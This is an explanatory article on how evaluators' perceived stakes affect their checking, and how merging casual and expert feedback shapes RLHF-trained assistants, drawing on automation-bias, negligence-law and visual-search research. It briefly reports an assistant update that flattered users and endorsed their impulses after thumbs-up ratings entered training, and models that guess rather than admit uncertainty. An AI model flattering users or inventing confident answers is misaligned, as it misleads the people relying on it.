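# How perceived stakes change the care of human evaluators, and what merging their feedback teaches AI models

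## How human judgments become training data

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on people's judgments of their answers. Evaluators rate single answers or pick the better of two, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind evaluators favoured. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made it prominent in 2022.

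People make these judgments in very different situations. Someone asks a chatbot for a film to watch that evening, likes the suggestion and taps "thumbs up". A pharmacist whom the developer pays by the hour reads two answers about the dose of a blood thinner and marks the better one. Both judgments can go into the same training set, where each record consists of a question, one or two answers, and a verdict. The record doesn't show whether the pharmacist looked up the dose or was tired and picked the answer that read better.

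*Scrutiny* is how much an evaluator does to find errors in an output before judging it. *Perceived stakes*, or how much the evaluator believes depends on the judgment, may affect scrutiny. *Merging* feedback means training on judgments from several settings as if they all came from one. If scrutiny differs between settings, a model that people consult about drugs could be trained partly on judgments made with the scrutiny people give to answers about films. This problem has no established literature under its own name. Psychologists have studied how people check machines, statisticians how to combine judges of unequal reliability, and machine-learning researchers what models learn from preference data, so some of the links between these fields rest on inference.

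### From a judgment to a model

The preference stage comes late in training, after a developer has taken a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. Writing ideal answers is slow and expensive, and for qualities such as tone or caution there is often no single correct one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. Developers therefore collect *preference comparisons*, which are judgments that one of two outputs is better.

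To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an evaluator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the two scores are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% if A leads by one point, 88% if it leads by two, and 95% if it leads by three. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the chance, so comparisons reveal only relative quality. An evaluator who prefers the less dangerous of two wrong doses produces the same kind of record as one who prefers a right dose to a wrong one.

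Nobody observes the scores, so the developer estimates them with a *reward model*, typically a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices evaluators made. If 88 of 100 evaluators prefer A, training pushes the gap between the two answers' scores towards two points; if 73 do, it pushes the gap towards one. The size of the gap therefore depends on the evaluators as well as the answers.

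Liu and colleagues note that the standard formula assumes the same preference mechanism produced every annotator's choices, though in practice annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Some researchers give each annotator a *rationality parameter*, a number for how reliably that person picks the better-scored answer. Anything else that shaped a verdict but didn't reach the reward model is *hidden context*, which is usually what needs scrutiny.

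Next comes reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process can find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model),

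where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. At this stage the reward model scores answers that no human has ever judged. A lesson it drew from film suggestions can affect its score for an answer about a dose, because one set of parameters produces both numbers. How much it does so in practice is an empirical matter.

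Developers can also skip the separate reward model. In *direct preference optimization* they start from a mathematical fact about the penalised objective above: for any reward r, the best possible assistant π gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(answer) × exp(r(answer) / τ),

where π₀ is the starting model. Solving for r shows that an answer's reward equals τ × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the reward of B from the reward of A. The gap in the Bradley–Terry formula then contains nothing except probabilities that the assistant and its starting model assign to the two answers, and the developer can fit the assistant to the comparisons in one step. This is simpler and cheaper. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, though, and it removes a stage at which a developer could test a reward model for careless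 lessons before they change the assistant.

### Where the feedback comes from

As of 2026, developers draw on users' ratings, paid raters, experts, and AI models that grade other models' answers. Few publish how they combine these sources.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Meta turned user ratings into training data. Meta used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on answers from its Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of messages received one, and the hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which people bonded with the AI. An answer with a heart counted as 1 and an answer without one as 0, so even users who never thought of rating anything supplied labels. The team built a dataset of a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict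 the hearts.

Han and colleagues kept these ratings apart from other feedback. A second reward model learned helpfulness from annotators' comparisons, and a third learned safety from expert annotators' comparisons. Each had its own prompts. The team combined the models' scores only during reinforcement learning, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for Love reactions. In a live test, the highest weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 28% over the version with zero weight, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The reward model for Love reactions also tended to give justified refusals low scores, since users rarely react to refusals with Love, and the team relied on the safety model to counteract this.

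Nvidia merged its sources earlier, in the data itself. For the open model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a single AI grader on HelpSteer3, a collection of human-annotated comparisons; part of a set of about 140,000 votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two AI models; and a blend of synthetic safety data. Nvidia's researchers used the same combination again in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), where the grader is a large language model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then scores and ranks them. The data mixes judgments from unpaid website visitors and recruited annotators, which is close to combining the film-goer's judgments with the pharmacist's. An AI grader like this still depends on human scrutiny, because its training data reflects how careful those visitors and annotators were.

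In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains with reward signals "from a variety of sources" and that their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. The post does not give the weights or describe what the primary signal consists of.

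Other public documents describe training data only by category. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the training data a "proprietary mix" and mentions crowd workers who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card's sections on training data and crowd workers don't give the number of workers, the share of data from each source or the method of mixing. OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, prepared under the EU's AI Act, describes the text as a mixture of public, partnership, synthetic and human-generated material. Google (2026) lists human-preference data as one category of post-training data in its EU summary for Gemini.

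Google's statements are also hard to reconcile. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists data from users of Google's products and users' interactions with the model as training data. Yet in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that asks developers about their practices, Google answered that humans create no new data for its model and that it uses no data from its other products. The two documents may concern different models. From such statements, an outsider cannot work out how much of a leading assistant's preference data comes from casual taps and how much comes from people who checked the answers.

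### Automation bias and complacency

The training process treats evaluators' verdicts as accurate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that this requires the evaluator to have a preference about the answer, the task to capture it, and the combined ratings of many evaluators to recover the truth when they disagree. They argue that the first two conditions often fail, partly because rating forms require an answer even from people with no view, and time pressure encourages snap judgments. In two datasets of ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency is only a rough sign of low scrutiny, since a careful person can waver over a hard question of values, but the result shows that the choice of whose judgments to include can change the verdict.

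For questions with a right answer, such as what dose to give, the older research on people who supervise machines is more directly useful. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. It leads to *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows the machine when it is wrong.

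Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured both in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each case contained one drug that the patient should not receive. Students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases without alerts and in 8.3% with correct alerts. In a third condition, the system overlooked the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead. Students then missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of cases and left out the safe one in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% without alerts. The researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them always to check the built-in drug reference. The students did poorly even without alerts, so a lack of knowledge probably explains part of the result. But every student worked under all three conditions,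 and as a group they missed more dangerous drugs with faulty alerts than with none.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized study in which physicians also showed automation bias in diagnosis when a language model's advice was wrong.

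Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's *Automation bias* (2011) defines a related idea, *complacency*, as insufficient monitoring of a machine's output. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), says complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the machine for the operator's attention. Automation bias also turns up in some single-task experiments, so a rater who does one comparison at a time may still be prone to it. In the prescribing study, neither interruptions nor more complicated cases made a significant difference to automation bias. Goddard and colleagues, who reviewed 74 studies, list workload, task complexity and time constraints among the conditions that affect it, and say that emphasising the user's accountability may reduce it.

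People can also look at evidence without using it. Lyell and colleagues note earlier experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after opening all the information they needed to refute it.

Applying these studies to preference data is an inference, because the students and radiologists used a machine's advice to reach a decision, whereas a rater grades the machine's answers. The two errors have plausible counterparts in rating. If both answers give the same wrong dose, a rater may miss it because nothing in either answer flags it. If one answer is wrong but fluent and confidently worded, a rater may prefer it to a correct one. Comparison also offers some protection that a single alert does not, because a rater who sees two different doses has a reason to look up the correct one.

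### Whose stakes

"High stakes" can describe several things that don't always occur together. The *evaluator's stakes* are what the evaluator gains or loses from the judgment, such as pay, a reprimand or lost time. The *user's stakes* are what the person relying on the answer gains or loses. *Perceived stakes* are what the evaluator believes about the stakes, and the evaluator can be wrong about both kinds.

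With the film suggestion, the evaluator is also the user, and little is at risk. A patient who asks a chatbot about a prescription and rates the reply is also both evaluator and user, but the patient's health is at risk. If the patient checks the answer, it is because of the pill and hardly because of the rating, and the developer benefits from the checking without paying for it. A mistake by the paid pharmacist may have no consequences for the pharmacist but could seriously harm patients who later rely on the trained model. Those patients are distant, and each comparison is one among many thousands, so a pharmacist who thinks "this is only training data" is not obviously wrong.

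The prescribing experiment had the same gap between the subject of a task and what depended on it. A clinical pharmacist on the research team judged one of the nine dangerous prescriptions potentially lethal, five serious and three significant. Such prescriptions could have harmed patients on a ward, but the experiment had no patients. The researchers offered the students two movie vouchers and a certificate for taking part, and tried to raise the perceived stakes only by telling them to act as if they were treating a real patient. Some students may have taken that instruction seriously while others treated the session as an exercise, and the error rates can't distinguish the two groups. A developer who files feedback under "medical" or "entertainment" faces the same difficulty, because the label records what the question was about but not what the evaluator believed was at risk.

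## When checking an answer is worth its cost

Checking takes time, so someone who believes that little depends on an answer has a reason to skip it. Whether the reason is a good one depends on four quantities. Let q be the chance that the answer contains an error, d the chance that checking finds it, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is q × L. With a check, it is c + q × (1 − d) × L, because checking costs something and still misses some errors. Checking is the cheaper course when

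q × d × L > c.

Suppose 5% of answers contain an error, a check finds 80% of errors, and each check takes a few minutes of someone's time, worth $0.50. Then q × d is 0.04, meaning a check finds an error in 4% of answers, and checking pays if a missed error would cost more than $12.50. A recipe with far too much salt might ruin $10 worth of food. Checking it would save 40 cents on average and cost 50 cents, so the cook can reasonably skip the check. A wrong dose of a blood thinner might put someone in hospital at a cost of $10,000, so the same check would save $400 on average.

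The same arithmetic shows when to stop checking. After one check finds no error, the chance that the answer is wrong drops from 5% to about 1%. A second check of the same quality is then worth its cost only if an error would lose more than $60, and a third only if it would lose more than about $300. These figures assume that the checks are independent. A person who looks up the same drug twice in the same book gains much less from the second look.

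The rule leaves out the chance that a check marks a correct answer as wrong and the effort of fixing an error once it is found. It also needs a small change for preference comparisons, where a check is useful only if it can change the verdict. There, q should be the chance that the answer that looks better at a glance is actually worse. If both answers give the same wrong dose, even a perfect check achieves nothing unless the form lets the rater mark both as wrong.

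### Negligence and the burden of precautions

American law has a well-known version of this rule, from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, men from the tug *Carroll* adjusted the lines that held a row of six barges to a Manhattan pier. The row soon broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in one of the barges, the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, the man in charge of the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before the row broke loose. The *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour, and the courts had to decide whether its owner shared the blame.

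In *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote for the Second Circuit that a vessel owner's duty depends on the probability P that the vessel breaks away, the severity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P × L. Lawyers call this the Hand formula. B corresponds to c in the checking rule, and P to q.

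The formula has no separate term for d, the chance that the precaution works, but the court took it into account when it divided the damages. It saw no reason to think that the tug's men would have listened to a protest from the bargee, so his presence would not have kept the barges at the pier, and d was close to zero for the collision. But he would have found the leak and called for help, so d was close to one for the sinking. The court therefore made the owner bear a third of the damage from the sinking and none from the collision.

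The main objection to the formula is that people rarely have numbers to put into it, and Hand gave none for B, P or L. H2O's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al*, an entry in an online law casebook, includes the question of whether anyone should try to turn reasonable care into algebra. Hand was cautious too. He wrote that there was no general rule about absent bargees, left open whether local custom should decide the matter at night, and added that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, unless he had an excuse.

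This objection matters more when the two sides of the inequality are close. In the blood thinner example, the expected saving is 800 times the cost of the check, so the estimates could be wildly wrong without changing the decision. In the recipe example, the comparison is 40 cents against 50, so a small error in any of the numbers could reverse the decision. The formula is therefore most useful for telling very dangerous cases from trivial ones.

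The loss L in Hand's formula includes harm to other people's vessels. A barge owner pays the bargee's wages, but strangers bear much of the harm when the bargee is absent, so the owner alone has too little reason to hire one. Legal liability makes him count the strangers' losses. Paid evaluators are in a similar position, since they do the work of checking while others bear much of the harm from missed errors, but they usually aren't liable for that harm.

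### How much evidence is enough

The Hand formula, which concerns how much someone should do before a possible accident, has a parallel in the philosophy of science, in an argument about how sure someone should be before accepting a claim. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses that evidence never completely verifies, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his examples, we should demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles, judged from a sample, is free of defects.

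Bruce Wavell writes in *Zygon* that Rudner's article revived a controversy about the place of values in science. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk". Heather Douglas returned to the argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research, such as classifying a borderline observation. In a 2009 statement quoted in *Inductive Risk*, she said that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

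Critics have replied since the 1950s that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave doctors, regulators or manufacturers to decide whether that is probable enough. This would keep the scientist's values out of the result and let people with different stakes use the same finding. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value.

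Most evaluators of AI answers can't report a probability instead of a verdict, as the critics say scientists can. A rater who must choose A or B can't record being 60% sure, so the choice includes a decision about how much evidence was enough. Someone who later merges the records can't recover that decision from them. Asking raters for their confidence would preserve some of this information, if they could judge their own confidence well.

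### Confidence targets for AI models

An AI model's *standard of care* is how much it checks, and how sure it needs to be, before it answers or acts. Researchers have made the second part precise with *confidence targets*, which set how sure a model should be before it answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models invent facts partly because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, then giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

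This penalty makes it worth answering at exactly the stated level of confidence. If p is the chance of being right, an answer earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is more than zero only when p is greater than t. The table shows what happens to a model that is 80% sure.

| Confidence target | Points for a wrong answer | Average points from answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
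| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | −1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | −3 | 0.2 |
| 90% | −9 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, although its formula yields 3. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use 3 in the later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They also explain that one penalty cannot suit every question, because inventing a meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for a lift.

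In that later paper, the researchers put 4,326 factual questions to four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As the stated target rose, the models declined to answer more often, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method meant to make a model's decision to answer or abstain depend on the target in the prompt. An earlier method by Wu and colleagues also put targets in the prompt, but it did not make behaviour vary with the target.

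Confidence targets have two drawbacks in everyday use. They treat all wrong answers to a question as equally bad, although a dose that is slightly too low and one that is ten times too high are very different mistakes. Users also rarely say how sure they want the model to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* paper. They point out in the earlier paper that when nobody states a target, no single model is best at every level of risk unless it is always right.

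The highest standard is the wrong one for low-stakes work, where light checking can be enough. A model that always uses the 90% target withholds every answer it is 80% sure of, including film suggestions and recipes for which the user would gladly accept a one-in-five chance of a mistake. According to the table, it loses 0.6 points per question where the 50% target would have been right, while a model that always uses the 50% target loses a full point per question where the 90% target would have been right. Too much human checking is also wasteful. With the numbers from the recipe example, checking a thousand recipes costs $500 and prevents $400 of spoiled food.

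Merging feedback can change this conclusion. A cook who glances at a recipe and taps "thumbs up" may have checked it carefully enough for dinner. But if that rating also helps train a model that answers questions about drugs, L includes more than a spoiled meal, and the cook has no way of knowing this. The extra loss depends on what the model learns from the rating, so the checking rule alone cannot determine whether the cook's feedback is good enough to merge.

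### What the evaluator stands to gain

So far L has stood for the whole loss, whoever bears it. This is appropriate for deciding how much evaluators should check, but to predict how much they will check, we need to know what they gain by it.

Consider a rater who earns a flat rate per item. The developer audits 2% of items and deducts $5 for each missed error. With the same error rate and the same chance of finding an error as before, the rater's expected gain from checking an item is

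0.05 × 0.8 × 0.02 × $5 = $0.004.

That is less than half a cent for a check that takes 50 cents' worth of unpaid time. The calculation leaves out the user's loss, so the result is the same for an answer about a recipe as for one about a blood thinner. Auditing every item would raise the gain only to 20 cents. At an audit rate of 2%, the deduction would have to exceed $625 for checking to pay. Other payment schemes change these figures, but under this one a rater who cares only about money should never check, and how carefully the rater works depends on the rater's own stakes instead of the user's.

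Hourly pay weakens the prediction. A pharmacist on an hourly wage loses no income by spending five minutes checking a dose, unless the employer sets quotas or drops slow raters. Checking still takes mental effort, so c isn't zero, but it may be well below 50 cents.

Most people also care somewhat about strangers. Let S be the rater's own expected loss from missing an error and a the weight that the rater gives to each dollar of someone else's loss. The rater then checks when

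q × d × (S + a × L) > c.

In the example, S is 10 cents, which is 2% of $5. For the $10,000 hospital stay, the rater will check if a is above roughly 0.00124, or about an eighth of a cent for each dollar the patient would lose. For the $10 dinner, a would have to be above 1.24, so the rater would have to care more about the cook's money than their own. A mildly conscientious rater would therefore check the dose but not the recipe, much as they would under the original rule.

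This calculation depends on what the rater believes. Someone who thinks a label has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever affecting a patient will treat the $10,000 loss as a $10 loss, and will check the dose no more carefully than the recipe. Perceived stakes could therefore change how carefully paid raters work even when they earn the same for every item. However, this argument is only arithmetic, and people may not weigh costs and benefits this way at all.

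### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people choose, perhaps without being aware of it, between the effort of checking an AI's output and the risk of accepting a mistake. Many researchers had attributed *overreliance*, which means following an AI output when it is wrong, to mental biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their proposal in five studies with a total of 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. They measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

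The researchers first varied how much effort it took to check the AI's suggestions. People who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong ones in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). The researchers then gave some people an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit, which went through a wall if the suggestion was wrong. In hard mazes (50 by 50), which take a lot of effort to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The path made no detectable difference in easy mazes, as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes but did not find one.

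People also accepted more wrong suggestions when the explanation listed the AI's route as written directions ("left, up, right") than when it highlighted the path. In an exploratory study, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, which made errors obvious. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions. The group is too small for a precise estimate, but the result fits the idea that people readily reject an error when finding it takes almost no effort.

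In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes, earning a bonus of $0.01 for each correct maze in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was high. The estimated difference was 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46), measured in the units of the researchers' statistical model rather than percentage points. Showing the highlighted path instead of the suggestion alone had an estimated effect of 2.47, so making errors easier to see had a larger estimated effect than raising the bonus fiftyfold.

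Under the checking rule, someone who expected the AI to be wrong on one maze in five would gain at most 0.2 × $0.50 = $0.10 by checking for the high bonus. The studies usually paid $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so that gain would cover 30 seconds of work. The low bonus would cover about half a second. If people weighed only the money, they would do some checking for the high bonus and almost none for the low one.

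In the last study, 76 people could give up part of their payment in exchange for an explanation. They would give up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People would therefore pay more for help that saved them more effort, as a cost-benefit theory predicts.

These results support the claim that an evaluator's own reward affects how carefully they check answers. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of the user's stakes, since nobody else was going to rely on the answers and a wrong exit harmed no one. Vasconcelos and colleagues used money as a stand-in for other benefits, including higher stakes, and state that they did not test high-stakes settings. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos describes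 the findings more broadly, as evidence that raising the stakes makes people engage with explanations. Other experiments address more directly whether people check more when someone else would suffer from a mistake.

The design may also have made the reward more noticeable than it would be in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately had each participant experience both bonuses and compare them, because people judge gains against a reference point. A rater who has only ever worked at one rate of pay can't make that comparison.

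### When errors are rare

The rule treats d as fixed, but how well a person checks can vary. In visual search experiments, people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect also appears outside the laboratory. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

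The rule justifies some reduction in effort when errors become rarer. If the share of answers with errors falls from 5% to 0.1%, the loss above which a 50-cent check pays for itself rises from $12.50 to $625, so it makes sense to skip the check for a $100 mistake. But for the $10,000 hospital stay, the check is still worth $8 on average, so evaluators should keep checking. The low-prevalence effect is dangerous because people may look less hard even when the check is still worth making.

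One explanation is that people give up sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* explains that when targets are rare, searchers inspect less of the image before deciding that nothing is there. They never look at many of the targets they miss. Stopping early could still reflect a rough calculation, in which a low perceived q makes further searching seem pointless.

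Other explanations for missed targets involve little calculation. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, some people develop a habit of pressing the "absent" button after many images without a target, and press it too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches by 60 people in which 10% or 50% of images contained a target. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. People whose minds have wandered have not decided that the loss is too small to justify more effort. Telling them that the stakes are high may help only until their attention drifts again.

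Even when the stakes are high, professionals can miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The 14 radiologists believed they were examining real patients, of whom about 1% had cancer, and they missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer and the radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their reading. They missed 12% of the cancers in that setting.

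Radiologists missed more in the clinic, where the perceived stakes were higher, than in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues consider poor motivation in the clinic an unlikely cause, since radiologists should be more motivated when they think a patient's health is at risk. But the two settings differed in other ways, and only one radiologist read each case in the clinic. Some of the extra misses may also have occurred because radiologists were more reluctant to call an ambiguous image suspicious there. False alarms were lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, though this difference was not statistically significant. The study shows that experts can miss many rare errors even when they perceive high stakes, though it doesn't rule out that high stakes help.

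Rewards can make up some of the loss. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect, and that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets carried different rewards than when all carried the same one. But when the rarer targets carried larger rewards, rarity had a stronger influence than reward. The searchers therefore departed from the checking rule, which multiplies q by L and so gives the same effort to a target that is ten times rarer but ten times more valuable.

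People who judge AI answers usually have to estimate q from the errors they have noticed. A rater who checks less will notice fewer errors, conclude that the model is reliable, and check even less. In Dratsch's experiment, ten correct suggestions were enough to win the radiologists' trust. Better models would strengthen this tendency because their errors are rarer. The remaining errors may matter more, because people are turning to chatbots for increasingly critical tasks, according to a study that Stanford HAI reported in October 2026.

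Habit could also carry over between topics. A rater who has approved forty film suggestions in a row may spend the same few seconds on the next answer, even if it concerns a blood thinner. The search experiments make this plausible but did not test it. Their participants looked for objects in images and could find most of them if they looked long enough. But a rater who doesn't know the drug can't tell a wrong dose from a right one by looking longer, and would need a reference to check it against.

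## What experiments find when the stakes are raised

According to the checking rule, people have more reason to check an answer when more depends on it. But checking harder may not catch more errors. Someone can spend twice as long on a problem and still get it wrong. In that case the effort of checking, c, has risen while d, the chance that the check finds an error, has stayed the same. Several experiments have raised the stakes and measured both effort and errors. People usually worked harder, but they caught more errors in only some experiments.

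### Large bonuses without AI

Psychologists discovered many common errors of reasoning by asking people hypothetical questions, with no reward for a right answer. Some economists objected that people would do better if real money depended on their answers. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments on the effects of paying for performance. The most common result was no change in average performance. Pay often helped in tasks where extra effort leads to better judgments, but Camerer and Hogarth noted that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives".

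Most experiments on such errors had used small payments, so very large ones might still have reduced them. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where they could afford a bonus larger than a typical student's monthly income. Each student first worked on one type of problem with no reward for accuracy, then on another type for a maximum bonus of either $1.30 or $130, assigned at random.

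In one of the problems, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The task is to estimate how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and about 95 without it will test positive, so the answer is 8 in 103, or about 7.8%. People usually give a much higher figure because they neglect how few of the women screened have cancer.

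Other problems tested whether an irrelevant number influenced students' estimates, or whether students knew which cards to turn over to test a rule. The last type came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

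In a study by Enke and colleagues, students took about 40% longer when they could earn $130 than when they could earn $1.30. Yet errors did not detectably fall in five of the six tasks, and the sample was large enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Only scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test clearly improved, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. With $130 at stake, error rates still ranged from 40% to 90%. The 68 experimental economists and students of the subject who were asked for predictions had expected much larger gains, averaging 25% between no bonus and the small one and another 25% between the small bonus and the large one.

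Enke and colleagues suggest that many students lacked a method for solving the problems, so trying harder didn't help. A student who rechecks the bat-and-ball problem can notice that the prices don't add up, but a student won't learn how to combine the mammogram figures by rereading them. Two other findings fit this explanation. Among students with the same bonus, those who took longer did barely better than the rest. Students working for $130 were about as confident in their answers as the others, so they may have realised that the extra time had not helped much.

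### Experiments in which people relied less on AI

An AI assistant can supply a wrong answer to an easily checked question, such as the bat-and-ball question, before someone has thought about it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test and optional access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In their first study, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer adopted it about 80% of the time.

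In their third study, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. They gave 238 online participants $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them immediately after every question whether they had been right. Another 212 people received neither the rewards nor the feedback. Among participants who consulted the chatbot, rewards and feedback raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. The share of its right answers that they followed also rose slightly, from 87.6% to 92.2%.

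The second change matters because people who merely trusted the chatbot less would also have rejected more of its right answers. These participants had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people chose when to consult the chatbot, so the two groups may have asked it about different questions.

Wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy considerably. Each participant answered one question without the chatbot, and rewards and feedback raised accuracy on these questions from 42.4% to 64.2%. On questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Accuracy was therefore about 12 percentage points lower with a faulty chatbot than with no chatbot in the group without rewards, and 19 points lower in the group with them. People in the second group reasoned better overall, but by this measure they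 were no less vulnerable to a faulty assistant.

The study can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. A reward gives people a reason to check, but they can also learn from feedback that the chatbot makes mistakes. Someone who has just lost $0.20 by copying a wrong answer may examine the next one more closely even if it carries no reward. Raters of AI answers rarely get feedback like this, so the jump from 20.0% to 42.3% is probably a poor guide to what they would do if they only believed that more was at stake.

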